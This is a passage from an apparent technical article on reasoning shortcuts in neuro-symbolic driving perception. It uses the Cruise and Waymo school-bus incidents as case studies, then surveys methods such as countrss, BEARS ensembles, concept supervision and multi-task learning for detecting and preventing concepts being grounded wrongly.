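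Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises three errors that Exponent identified. The car failed to detect the woman's location, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. Koopman adds that the car itself blocked much of the lidar's view of her near the bumper. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not classify or track them. The car finally stopped because a wheel was slipping, not because it had recognised a trapped person.

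Of the three cases, this one comes closest to a concept feeding a rule, because the software falsely reported a side impact and a rule then made the car pull over. Cruise located the defect in the collision detection software and said that the updated version would have kept the car stationary. Koopman also faults the response. The car had recent evidence that a pedestrian had been struck and then lost from view, and he argues that it should not have moved again without a remote operator's approval. That rule would have kept the car stationary even if the impact category was wrong. Exponent named errors in location and sensing, and the published account does not trace them to a concept trained through driving decisions.

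Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had driven just over five million miles in total, according to a law firm's report on the incident that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The estimated rate implies an expected 0.05 to 0.5 such collisions over that distance, so the fleet could easily have driven that far without revealing the fault.

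### School buses, 2025 and 2026

On 17 October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began examining how Waymo's driverless cars behave around school buses. A Waymo car had passed a stopped bus in Atlanta a month earlier, according to School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student*. Texas officials reported at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software, but more incidents followed in Austin.

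On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction while the bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended, according to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

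In this case the car's software evidently had a category for what the law requires, since it asked about both the bus and its signals. A person supplied the false value for that category, and the car acted on it. Texas law requires drivers to remain stopped, and a car that has the signals recorded as inactive will apply that law incorrectly however well engineers have written the rule. The preliminary findings do not explain why the agent answered "No", or what the car's own perception had reported before it asked.

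Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that he was confident the company's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). The lack of collisions does not show that the cars recognised the signals, because an illegal pass is harmless when no child is crossing. Koopman concludes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the December recall did not completely fix the problem. The NTSB later added a 25 March 2026 incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

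As of its preliminary findings in March 2026, NTSB had not determined a probable cause for the January case or the others in Austin. The other cars may have failed in different ways. A car that did not ask for help may have missed the bus, seen the bus but not its signals, or recognised both and planned wrongly. Its internal reports from the seconds before it passed the bus would help show which happened.

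## How grounding errors can be detected

A high action score is not evidence of correct concepts if every concept map that fits the training data leads to the same decisions. With complete data, 27 maps fit the simple stop rule, and all of them get the same score on a test set from the same kinds of roads. High confidence in the decisions isn't evidence of correct concepts either. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* reports results for DeepProbLog trained on MNIST-Half, a digit-adding task in which the training sums fix the meaning of 0 but not of 1 to 4. On average, the model's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 2 percentage points for the sums, but by 69 points for the digits.

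Developers therefore have to examine the rule before training, or the concepts afterwards.

### Counting shortcuts before training

The count of 27 took one line of arithmetic because it assumed complete data and a network that can learn any map. Bortolotti and colleagues wrote a program called countrss for tasks where these assumptions fail. It takes the written rule and a list of the true concept combinations in the training data, and counts the concept maps that give the correct action for every combination on the list. It needs neither images nor a trained network.

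The program represents a map as a grid of zeros and ones. Each row stands for a true value, such as "red light" or "no pedestrian", and each column for a value the network outputs. A 1 means the network outputs the column's value when the row's value is the true one. For example, if the network swaps red lights and pedestrians, the row "red light" has a 1 in the column "pedestrian".

countrss then writes a logical formula with a variable for each cell. One part of the formula requires every true value to have exactly one reported value. Another requires the rule to derive the correct action from the reported concepts, for each combination on the list. Each way of filling the grid that satisfies the formula is a map that training cannot reject, so counting maps becomes a matter of counting the formula's solutions. For larger tasks, countrss uses an approximate counter, ApproxMC, which randomly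 cuts the set of solutions into roughly equal parts, counts one part and multiplies. The estimate lies within a chosen tolerance of the true number with a chosen probability.

The grid is compact because it treats the concepts separately. For 21 yes-or-no concepts, it has 42 × 42 = 1,764 cells, while a full concept map needs an entry for each of about two million combinations. Marconato and colleagues point out that without this separation, the formula would have far more variables than current solvers can handle.

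The count leaves out many errors. In the program's strictest setting, each report can depend on only one object, and no two reports can depend on the same object. The simple stop rule allows two ways to pair reports with objects. Each report can match its object, negate it, or ignore it and always be yes or always be no. That makes 2 × 4² = 32 candidate maps, of which only the correct map and the complete swap fit complete data. The error from the opening example is not among the candidates, because its "red light" report depends on both objects.

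Here the count of 2 still indicates a possible shortcut, but in other tasks the separation could give false reassurance. Suppose the labels distinguish driving on, stopping at the line for a red light alone, and giving way whenever a pedestrian is present. Under the strict setting, only the correct map fits. But a network that processes the whole image could omit the red light from its report whenever it reports a pedestrian. The scenes "pedestrian only" and "both" share a label, so each can be reported as either one. This gives 2 × 2 = 4 maps that fit, and three of them are shortcuts.

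Bortolotti and colleagues tried countrss on two rules with three concepts each. The first requires all three concepts to hold, and the second is the parity rule from the earlier experiments. Each rule has 6 × 4³ = 384 candidates.

| Training data | Maps that fit "all three hold" | Maps that fit parity |
|---|---|---|
| All eight combinations | 6 | 24 |
| One combination, for which the rule holds | 48 | 192 |
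| One combination, for which it does not hold | 336 | 192 |

These counts include the correct map, so the first rule has five shortcuts even with complete data, all of them permutations of the three names. Before paying for labels, a developer could use the program to check how far adding a combination to the list lowers the count. For the stop rule, leaving out scenes with a pedestrian but no red light raises the strict count from 2 to 4.

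The list of true combinations can be hard to obtain because a dataset with only action labels doesn't contain it. A developer who assumes that every combination occurs will get too low a count if some don't. countrss also relies on the same assumptions about the data as the counting theorem. Bortolotti and colleagues state that it covers every task in their suite except BDD-OIA, the only one with real road images.

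### Certifying that no shortcut exists

To rule out shortcuts altogether, it is enough to search for one alternative to the intended map rather than count every shortcut. Takemura and colleagues do this with Answer Set Programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver searches for all assignments that satisfy a set of constraints.

The procedure takes as input the network outputs, the concept names, the constraints from the rule and data, and the intended assignment of names to outputs. It first checks that the intended assignment satisfies every constraint. It then excludes that assignment and uses a solver to search for another that also satisfies them. If the solver finds none, the task has no shortcuts of the kind searched for. Otherwise, the procedure returns the alternatives, so a developer can see which names could be confused.

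The first check can expose faulty constraints. If they came from BDD-OIA's incomplete left-turn annotations, even the intended assignment would violate them, and the procedure would report an error before looking for shortcuts.

Takemura and colleagues applied the procedure to eight tasks, which took between 0.29 and 0.53 seconds each. The table shows how many shortcuts the solver found when each name had to belong to exactly one output, and when outputs could share a name. The search stopped if it reached 10,000 shortcuts.

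| Task | One name per output | Shared names allowed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half | 0 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 0 | 4 |
| MNIST-XOR | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 1 | 35 |
| Kandinsky (reduced) | 3,455 | 10,000 or more |
| CLE4EVR | 5,759 | 10,000 or more |
| BDD-OIA | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more |
| SDD-OIA | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more |

Two digit tasks passed the one-to-one check, but none of the eight tasks passed when outputs could share a name, as in the opening example. A network that processes the whole image could have shortcuts that neither column covers.

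The short run times are partly due to small inputs. The researchers used two to eight samples for each of the four non-digit tasks and cut the Kandinsky task from 18 concepts to 8. Listing every combination of the original 18 three-valued concepts would produce about 387 million (3¹⁸) cases. Small samples are enough for a certificate because more data can only remove alternatives. A failed check is weaker evidence, since more data might remove the alternatives that caused it to fail.

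Even a valid certificate describes the task, not a particular network. It guarantees correct concepts only if a model fits its action labels essentially perfectly, and the models trained on BDD-OIA are far from doing so. Neither kind of check matters much for a production detector trained on annotated pedestrians.

### Comparing reports with annotations

The most direct way to detect grounding errors in a trained network is to compare the concepts it predicts with the true concepts on annotated images. This works for any network that outputs named concepts, including a production detector, because the test doesn't depend on how the network learned them.

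In an imaginary test set of 100 images, 40 show neither a red light nor a pedestrian, 30 show only a red light, 20 only a pedestrian, and 10 both. The first network in the table labels pedestrians as red lights, as in the opening example, and the second swaps the two concepts. With either network, the car always stops when it should. The table is a condensed confusion matrix that shows which combination each network outputs for each true combination.

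| True scene | Images | Report of the first network | Report of the second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 40 | neither | neither |
| red light only | 30 | red light | pedestrian |
| pedestrian only | 20 | red light | red light |
| both | 10 | red light | both |

The first network reports a red light in 60 images and is right in 40 of them, so its precision is 67%. It misses no red lights, which makes its recall 100% and its F1 score for "red light" 80. Its F1 score for "pedestrian" is 0. The second network scores 29 on both concepts. F1 scores for individual concepts reveal both errors, but only the confusion matrix shows what the networks report instead. The F1 score for "pedestrian" would also be 0 if the network reported nothing when a pedestrian was present, which is far more dangerous.

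Bortolotti and colleagues also use a measure called concept collapse, which indicates how far a network merges different scenes into the same report:

collapse = 1 − p / m,

where p is the number of concept combinations that the network reports at least once and m is the number that appear among either the true or the reported combinations. The first network uses only two of the four combinations, so its collapse is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The second network uses all four, so its collapse is 0, the same as for a network with perfect concepts. A clean swap is invisible to this measure.

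This also happens with trained networks. In the parity task with four handwritten bits, DeepProbLog got only about half of the bits right, but its collapse was 0.01. On the rendered traffic scenes of SDD-OIA, the CLIP-based model had the lowest collapse of the five models (0.23) and the lowest concept score (43). The measure is sensitive to stray errors, because a single report counts as much as a thousand. If the first network reported "pedestrian only" in one image, its collapse would fall from 0.5 to 0.25.

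Annotating a test set is much cheaper than annotating a training set, but the test set may still have too few rare scenes to measure the error rate on them precisely. BDD-OIA's test set probably contains only about 33 images labelled with a person. Even if a network got all 33 right, its true error rate on such images could be as high as 9%, at 95% confidence. To get that limit below 1%, a developer would need about 300 independent images without an error. Frames of the same pedestrian from one video would not count as independent.

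### Looking for disagreement between models

Developers who lack concept annotations can train several models to the same action score and compare the concepts they predict. If the task has no shortcuts, all models that fit the action labels perfectly must predict the same concepts. If the task has many shortcuts, different training runs may produce models that predict different concepts. Disagreement between models about a concept suggests that the action labels do not determine it.

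Repeating the training with different random starting weights may not be enough, because the runs can all find the same shortcut. BEARS, short for "be aware of reasoning shortcuts", therefore rewards models for disagreeing. It works as follows:

1. Train a first concept extractor through the rule in the usual way.
2. Train a second extractor on the same labels, with a bonus for reporting different concepts from the first.
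3. Add further extractors in the same way, usually until there are between five and ten.
4. For each new image, average the probabilities that the extractors give to each concept combination.
5. Treat a concept as unreliable if the averaged probabilities are spread over conflicting reports.

Each new extractor maximises

log-likelihood of the labels + γ₁ · KL(new extractor ‖ average of all extractors) + γ₂ · entropy of the new extractor.

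KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ weight the two bonuses.

Suppose the first extractor reports a lone pedestrian as "red light only" with probability 1. If the second does the same, its KL bonus is 0. If it reports "pedestrian only" instead, the average gives each report a probability of one half, and the bonus is ln 2, or about 0.69. Both extractors still derive "stop", so the disagreement doesn't lower the likelihood. On an empty road, any report other than "neither" would lead to the wrong action, so the likelihood term keeps both extractors reporting "neither". The average then gives "neither" a probability of 1 on the empty road but is split between two reports for the pedestrian, and this split warns a developer that the pedestrian report may be wrong.

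In a direct test on MNIST-Half, the BEARS ensemble was confident about 0 and uncertain about the other four digits, as it should have been. The competing methods were overconfident about those four.

### Calibration on driving data

On BDD-OIA, nobody knows exactly which concepts the labels determine, so the researchers measured calibration instead. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the reports it makes with 80% confidence are right. To compute the expected calibration error, the researchers group reports by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The error ranges from 0 to 1. Computing it requires annotations, but training the ensemble does not.

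The table shows the error for all concepts jointly and for the concepts that belong to each action, averaged over five runs.

| Method | All concepts | Forward and stop | Right turn | Left turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| with Monte Carlo dropout | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| with Laplace approximation | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| with deep ensemble | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
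| with probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| with BEARS | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of one trained network, and the Laplace approximation considers small changes to its weights. Both stay close to a single solution, so they mostly repeat its shortcut with slight variations. Like BEARS, the deep ensemble trains several diverse networks, but its diversity bonus ignores the rule. It improved calibration far less than BEARS did, which suggests that developers who only compare a few varied networks could miss many errors.

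BEARS reduced the calibration error for the forward and stop concepts, which matter most here, from 0.75 to 0.14, but the error for all concepts jointly was still very high at 0.58. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model recognizes concepts correctly. If half the images contained a pedestrian, a model that gave "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5 for every image would be perfectly calibrated but unable to identify which images contained one.

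Training time grows in proportion to the number of extractors, which may be acceptable for a small network on top of a fixed detector. Running five to ten full perception networks on every frame in a car would take much more computation, though a developer could instead use the ensemble only for testing.

### What agreement and disagreement leave open

Several models can agree on the same mistake. If red lights are easier to pick out than people, most training runs may learn to report both as "red light". If nine in ten runs did so, five independently trained models would all share the shortcut with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. The bonus in BEARS makes this less likely but can't rule it out, because a small ensemble covers only a few of the possible maps. The theoretical guarantee behind the method may require as many extractors as there are maps that fit, which is 27 even for the simple stop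 rule.

Disagreement is ambiguous too, because real models do not fit the data perfectly. They may disagree about a distant figure because the image is blurred. In the BEARS experiment on BDD-OIA, where the action score was around 72, some of the disagreement surely comes from ordinary recognition errors. A person who looks at the disputed images can often tell these errors from grounding errors, and the images are good candidates for annotation.

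### Why independent concepts hide the doubt

A single network could in principle represent the same uncertainty as an ensemble, but one trained with DeepProbLog cannot, because DeepProbLog treats the concept predictions as independent. If the network predicts a red light with probability a and a pedestrian with probability b, the stop probability is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). This equals 1 only if a or b is 1, so to fit a "stop" label perfectly, the network must assign probability 1 to at least one of the two concepts, even if the labels don't indicate which one is correct.

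The model also cannot approach the right answer gradually, because training keeps raising the probabilities of two equal reports. With a = b = 0.9, the stop probability is 0.99, but the model assigns probability 0.81 to "both", although only one object is in view. Its output should express that exactly one of the two reports is true but leave open which one. BEARS can express this because it averages whole combinations from several extractors, each of which may be certain.

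*Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) examines this limitation. According to Takemura and colleagues' summary, the independence assumption prevents models from correctly representing uncertainty over combinations of concepts, which makes them less aware of their shortcuts. The matter is disputed, and another 2025 paper is titled *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*.

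*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* removes the limitation within a single model. The model starts with all concepts hidden and fills them in over several steps. For the lone pedestrian, it might first set "red light" to "yes" or "no" with equal probability, then set "pedestrian" to the opposite value. Repeated runs would give "red light only" half the time and "pedestrian only" the other half, and every run would lead to "stop". Within each step, the model still treats the concepts as independent, which keeps the calculation manageable.

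Van Krieken and colleagues claim strong calibration for this model on synthetic and real tasks, including rule-based driving. Its concept score on BDD-OIA was slightly below that of BEARS, so the newer model has no clear advantage in identifying concepts in driving images. Its main advantage is that only one model has to be trained instead of five or ten, though it must run several times for each image.

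### Monitoring inputs on the road

An out-of-distribution input monitor runs while the car drives and estimates how much each camera image differs from the training images. A common design compares the perception network's internal numbers for the new image with those for the training images, and raises an alarm if the distance between them exceeds a threshold. Some designs instead train a network to reproduce familiar images and measure how badly it reproduces the new one. Others treat low confidence in the perception network's output as a sign that the image is unfamiliar.

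The developer sets the threshold on familiar images that were not part of training. If 1% of these score above it and the camera delivers ten images per second, the monitor will raise a false alarm about once every ten seconds. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but lets more unfamiliar images through. The developer can also reduce false alarms by requiring several suspicious images in a row, but this delays the warning.

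Such a monitor can help in snow or fog, but it fails in the ambulance case. The training data contained many pedestrians on ordinary streets, so an image of another one is close to that data. When the crew switches on emergency mode, the rule changes but the image doesn't. Because the monitor's result depends only on the image, no threshold can make it respond to the switch.

It is less clear whether a monitor would detect new combinations of familiar objects. If no training image contained both a pedestrian and a red light, the monitor might flag the whole scene as unusual, or it might raise no alarm because each object is familiar. A developer could add a second monitor that checks whether the reported combination of concepts occurred in training. This monitor would flag the scene if the network correctly reported "both". But in the most dangerous maps, the network reports "neither", and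 the second monitor would classify the scene as an ordinary empty road.

Comparing reports with a separate source tests the grounding more directly. A car could check each red-light report against a map of traffic lights, and each "no pedestrian" report against objects that its lidar detects in the road. A red-light report on a street without traffic lights would be a reason to keep braking and record a fault. The check can be wrong too, because maps may omit temporary lights at roadworks and lidar may detect an object without identifying it. It helps only if the second source was not trained on the same driving decisions.

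An ensemble whose members use conflicting concepts could also give a warning in the ambulance. Suppose half of the extractors classify the lone pedestrian as "red light only" and half as "pedestrian only". Under the ordinary rule, both classifications lead to "stop". Under the emergency rule, "red light only" leads to "go", so the averaged stop probability falls from 1 to 0.5. A single network that assigned probability 1 to "red light only" would give a stop probability of 0. The ambulance's software could treat 0.5 as a reason to stop or to alert the driver.

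Bortolotti and colleagues did not include BEARS in their ambulance test, so the closest evidence comes from tests on sums of digits. On sums missing from the training data, BEARS reduced the calibration error of DeepProbLog's answers from 0.92 to 0.39, but that of the Semantic Loss only from 0.95 to 0.75. Without BEARS, the models got nearly all of these sums wrong, and the main benefit of adding it was lower confidence in their answers.

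## How grounding errors can be prevented

To prevent reasoning shortcuts, developers have to change one of the four factors behind them (the rule, the training data, the training objective or the architecture) so that fewer concept maps fit. For the simple stop rule with complete data, we can count how many of the 27 maps remain after each remedy, and how many of those would still make the ambulance drive past a pedestrian under its emergency rule.

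### Annotating the concepts

Concept supervision keeps the action labels and adds a term to the training objective. This term grows whenever a reported concept differs from its annotation. The table shows the results for different amounts of annotation.

| Annotations added to the action labels | Maps left | Maps that drive on past a pedestrian in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| none | 27 | 15 |
| "red light" in every scene | 4 | 2 |
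| "pedestrian" in every scene | 4 | 0 |
| both concepts, but only in scenes with a single hazard | 3 | 1 |
| both concepts in every scene | 1 | 0 |

Full annotation fixes the report for each of the four scenes, so only the correct map remains. If the annotators skip scenes with both a pedestrian and a red light, the "stop" label still allows three reports for those scenes, one of which omits the pedestrian.

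The middle rows show that the choice of which concept to annotate matters. Annotating only pedestrians leaves three shortcuts, but their only error is to get the red light wrong when a pedestrian is present, and the ambulance has to stop then anyway. Marconato and colleagues likewise advise developers to supervise the concepts that a new task must distinguish, and to worry less about distinctions such as the type of obstacle.

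Annotation requires human labour, and annotating every combination of concepts soon becomes impossible. BDD-OIA has far more conceivable combinations of its 21 concepts than training images. A sufficiently flexible network could identify the concepts correctly in every annotated combination and still get the others wrong. In practice, developers rely on the network to process a pedestrian in a new combination as it does the pedestrians in its training images, which is more likely if the architecture processes objects separately.

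### Choosing which images to annotate

Some annotations rule out more maps than others. Annotating empty roads rules out none of the 27, because the "go" label already determines the report for those scenes. Annotating lone pedestrians cuts the number to 9, adding lone red lights cuts it to 3, and adding scenes with both leaves one.

A developer who lacks concept labels can use disagreement between models to choose which images to have annotated. If the members of a BEARS ensemble disagree about an image of a pedestrian, the developer sends it to an annotator, retrains the ensemble and repeats the process. This is active learning, in which the model's uncertainty determines what people label next. According to Marconato and colleagues, this method needs fewer concept annotations than choosing images by the uncertainty of a single neuro-symbolic predictor. A single predictor may assign probability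 0.99 to a red light when the image shows a pedestrian, so a search for uncertain predictions would miss that image.

The method requires several training runs per round. A developer can also annotate a small random sample to catch mistakes that all members of the ensemble share.

### Annotation by vision-language models

A vision-language model can answer "is there a pedestrian in the road?" for thousands of images at little cost, and several research groups now use such answers as concept annotations. But the answers contain errors. Marconato and colleagues cite 2025 studies by Debole and colleagues and by Wüst and colleagues as evidence that large pre-trained models can fail on basic visual concepts. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* also reported low concept accuracy for rendered traffic scenes, though this is weak evidence of how reliably a current model recognises a pedestrian.

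Whether the annotating model's errors are random or systematic matters more than its overall error rate. If it misses one pedestrian in ten at random, a network trained on its answers will tend to report pedestrians with a probability of about 0.9, which is still above the 0.5 threshold for a yes. But if the annotating model always misses people in wheelchairs, the network learns to miss them too.

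Action labels can expose some of these errors. If the annotating model detects no hazard in an image labelled "stop", the rule derives "go", and the developer can use this contradiction to flag the image for a person to check. If the model labels a lone pedestrian as a red light, the rule still derives "stop", so the check misses the error. For a scene with a hazard, the check catches only one of the three possible wrong answers. The other two are exactly those that a reasoning shortcut would also produce.

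Another problem is that BDD-OIA uses "person" to mean someone who gives the driver a reason to act. A model that marks every visible person will include people on the pavement, which contradicts many "go" labels even though the detections are correct. Asking the model a more precise question might reduce these conflicts, but the developer would still have to compare a sample of the answers with human annotations.

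### Training on several rules

Multi-task learning trains one concept extractor through several rules at once. This changes the rule factor, because a map has to give the right answer under every rule. Marconato and colleagues proved in 2023 that multi-task learning leaves the same deterministic maps as training on a single rule that joins all the rules with "and".

The ambulance's emergency rule is a natural second task to add to the stop decision. A third could be deciding whether the car must wait for a signal to change, which depends only on the red light. The table lists the reports that remain possible for each true scene as the tasks are added.

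| True scene | Stop rule alone | With the emergency rule | With the signal task as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | neither | neither | neither |
| red light only | red light, pedestrian or both | red light | red light |
| pedestrian only | red light, pedestrian or both | pedestrian or both | pedestrian |
| both | red light, pedestrian or both | pedestrian or both | both |
| Maps left | 27 | 4 | 1 |

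The emergency rule cuts 27 maps to 4, and the signal task leaves only the correct one. However, this approach saves less annotation than it seems to. In an emergency, the ambulance stops if and only if there is a pedestrian, so labeling images with that decision amounts to labeling pedestrians. Likewise, labeling images for the signal task amounts to labeling red lights. Together, the two new tasks determine both concepts even without the original stop labels.

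Extra tasks save work when their labels don't come from an annotator. Recordings from real ambulances, for example, would supply emergency decisions, but they might contain no scene with both a pedestrian and a red light. In that case, 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 maps would fit, and under two of them the ambulance would drive on when both are present.

An additional task can help less than it seems to. Marconato and colleagues give an example with two sums of handwritten digits, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network can get both sums right while misreading 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6. A second label that says whether the first digit is larger excludes this reading, because 3 + 2 is read as 1 + 4, and 1 is not larger than 4. But the network can still misread the digits as 1, 4, 3 and 6 and get both labels right for each sum.

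They recommend using the product as the second label instead, and say that only the correct reading then fits. This is not quite right for these two examples, because neither a sum nor a product depends on the order of the digits. A network that swaps 4 and 5 still gets 9 and 20, and one that swaps 2 and 3 still gets 5 and 6. Four readings therefore fit the sum and product, and using all three labels together leaves only the correct one.

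A 2023 experiment tested multi-task learning with three training pairs. All three neuro-symbolic methods had an F1 score of 0 for the digits when trained on sums alone. Their scores ranged from 38 to 78 when trained on products alone and were at least 98 when trained on both. The overview lists no test of multi-task learning on driving images.

### Forbidding red and green together

An engineer can also edit the rule. Marconato and colleagues suggest adding a constraint that a red and a green light never occur together, to stop the network from reporting pedestrians as red lights. If someone crosses while the light is green, a network that makes this error reports both red and green. The edited rule excludes that combination, so the network no longer fits the "stop" label.

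This works only if the training data contain pedestrians under green lights and the network reports green lights correctly. The constraint never applies to a pedestrian on a street without signals. If the network doesn't report green lights correctly, it can report the pedestrian as a red light and leave out the green one, which satisfies both the constraint and the label.

With a third concept for green lights and the constraint in force, there are six possible true scenes. Suppose the data contain all six and the network always reports green correctly. The edit then reduces the number of maps that fit the stop labels from 81 to 27, because a pedestrian under a green light has one acceptable report instead of three. The edit does not change which reports are acceptable for scenes without a green light. If the network can also report green incorrectly, the edit only reduces the number of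 maps from 5,184 to 1,024.

The edit may help more than these counts indicate. A network that can learn any map could report a pedestrian as a red light except when the light is green, but this is more complicated than recognising pedestrians the same way in every scene. Training might therefore lead the network to report pedestrians correctly in all scenes, not only those with a green light. Nobody appears to have tested this, and the overview's comparison lists no experiment with rule editing on any task.

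Editing a rule takes little computation but requires someone who knows the traffic situation well. For example, many junctions show a red light for traffic going straight and a green arrow for traffic turning left. A constraint that covers every visible lamp would rule out such a scene, so it has to apply only to the signals for one direction of travel.

### Computing each concept from its own part of the image

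Changing the architecture can be even more effective than adding rules. If the "red light" report depends only on the lamp and the "pedestrian" report only on the person, then with complete data, only the correct map fits the stop rule. But a street scene does not come divided by concept, and a program must already be able to recognize a pedestrian to cut one out of the scene.

An object-centred detector comes close. It first proposes boxes around anything that looks like an object, without naming it, and then applies the same small classifier to each box. Suppose the classifier must call each relevant object either "red light" or "pedestrian" and learns only from stop and go labels. It has two choices for lamps and two for people, so four maps fit:

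- lamps and people both get their correct names;
- the two names are swapped;
- both are called "red light";
- both are called "pedestrian".

The opening error is among them, because separating objects does not name them. But the architecture makes each annotation much more useful. If the classifier treats all people alike and all lamps alike, one annotated example of each rules out every map but the correct one, and this also holds for combinations that never appeared in training. Forbidding red and green together becomes more useful too. If the detector reports green lights correctly and the data contain people crossing under them, the constraint excludes both maps that call people red lights, leaving the correct map and the one that calls everything a pedestrian.

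A theorem by Wang and colleagues, summarised by Marconato and colleagues, helps explain why training on stop decisions alone does not settle which concept is which. It applies when one shared function reads all k parts of an input. Training on labels can then guarantee correct concepts only if inputs made of k identical parts get a different label for each value the parts can take. Sums of two digits meet this condition, since two 3s make 6 and two 4s make 8. The stop rule does not, because two red lights and two pedestrians both mean "stop". Even when the condition holds, the concept error may shrink slowly, in proportion to the k-th root of the label error. For two digits, a 1% error in the sums allows an error of around 10% in the digits.

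The remedy also has practical drawbacks. On BDD-OIA, developers need either annotated boxes, which are rarely available, or boxes from a detector such as YOLO or Fast R-CNN, which introduce their own errors. Some concepts, such as a clear road, do not belong to any single object. The 2023 experiments on BDD-OIA lost the separation between objects because they combined the detected objects into one list of numbers for the whole image.

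Production detectors usually learn to label their boxes from annotations, so they combine the architecture with concept supervision. This rules out the four-way ambiguity, as long as later training does not undo it.

### Prototypes from a few examples

Andolfi and Giunchiglia reduce the amount of annotation needed by comparing each image with a handful of labelled examples. The network turns every image into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives its position in an abstract space. The prototype of a concept value is the average position of its labelled examples. The closer a new image lies to a prototype, the higher the probability of that value. If an image lies at distance 1 from the prototype for "pedestrian" and 4 from the prototype for "no pedestrian", a standard conversion of distances into probabilities gives "pedestrian" a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻³), or about 0.95.

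An extra term in the training objective requires the labelled examples to lie close to their own prototypes, while the action labels shape the positions of all other images. If the concepts form separate clusters, one labelled example per concept reduces the number of deterministic shortcuts to the level of full concept supervision, which is one map for the stop rule.

The guarantee depends on the clusters, but training on action labels does not ensure that they form. A flexible network could place the few labelled pedestrians near their prototype and all other lone pedestrians near the "red light" prototype, and still predict every "stop" label correctly. Assuming clusters rules out this case but does not show that training avoids it. The assumption is most plausible when a concept has a characteristic appearance. Marconato and colleagues warn that good prototypes are hard to define where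 concepts are entangled or lack a clear visual form. A whole street frame with a distant pedestrian is a difficult case of this kind.

### Reconstruction and renaming

The remaining remedies need no concept annotations. A reconstruction penalty adds a second network, a decoder, trained to rebuild the image from the reported concepts and additional numbers that describe style, such as lighting. If two different scenes produce the same reported concepts, the decoder cannot rebuild both accurately, and the penalty rises.

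In the ideal case, six maps remain, one for each way to match the three "stop" scenes one to one with the three "stop" reports. Under four of them, the car drives on past a pedestrian in an emergency.

Even the reduction to six assumes that the style numbers carry no information about concepts. If they do, the network can encode a pedestrian in the style numbers while labeling it a red light in its concept output, and the decoder can still draw a person. Marconato and colleagues consider reconstruction impractical for real road images without extra information such as object boxes or outlines.

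Once every scene produces a different report, a developer can try to rename the network's outputs after training by comparing them with a few annotated images. Exchanging the two names fixes only one of the 26 shortcuts, the one in which the network has swapped its two concepts. A lookup table from reported to true combinations of concepts could undo all five shortcuts that remain after reconstruction, but it would need about two million rows for 21 concepts. No renaming can help if the network reports pedestrians and red lights identically, because the report no longer contains the difference.

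Contrastive learning is another method intended to keep scenes apart. It trains the network to give altered copies of one image the same concepts and different images different concepts. This is not guaranteed to reduce the number of shortcuts. The alterations need care because a colour shift, which is a common choice, could turn a red lamp amber. Two different photographs of lone pedestrians should receive the same concepts, but the method discourages this if it contrasts them with each other.

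### Entropy, smoothing and abduction

The entropy penalty compares how often the network uses each value of a concept. For k yes-or-no concepts it is

1 − (1/k) Σ H(pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the average probability of concept i over many images and H is the entropy in bits. It reaches 0 when the network reports every concept in exactly half of the images. The table applies it to the imagined set of 100 images used earlier, of which 40 show an empty road, 30 only a red light, 20 only a pedestrian and 10 both.

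| Report whenever there is a hazard | "Red light" reported | "Pedestrian" reported | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 40% | 30% | 0.07 |
| the two concepts swapped | 30% | 40% | 0.07 |
| always "red light" | 60% | 0% | 0.51 |
| always both | 60% | 60% | 0.03 |

The penalty strongly discourages the opening error, but it is the same for a swap as for the truth, and it is lower for a network that always reports both hazards than for a correct one. It also pushes the network to report rare concepts far too often, such as "person", which fewer than 1% of BDD-OIA clips carry. The penalty is easy to add, takes little compute, and raised the concept score in the 2023 driving experiment, but no theorem shows that it reduces the number of shortcuts.

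Smoothing limits the model's confidence. In the version that Yang and colleagues analyse, the most probable concept combination may be at most η times as probable as the least probable one. With η = 10, the best fit to a "stop" label gives "neither" a probability of 1/31 and each of the three stop combinations 10/31, whichever hazard is in view. This guarantees a finite concept loss, here −ln(10/31), or about 1.13. But the car can no longer tell from these probabilities whether it is facing a lamp or a person. Smoothing also limits the probability of "go" on an empty road to 10/13, or 77%.

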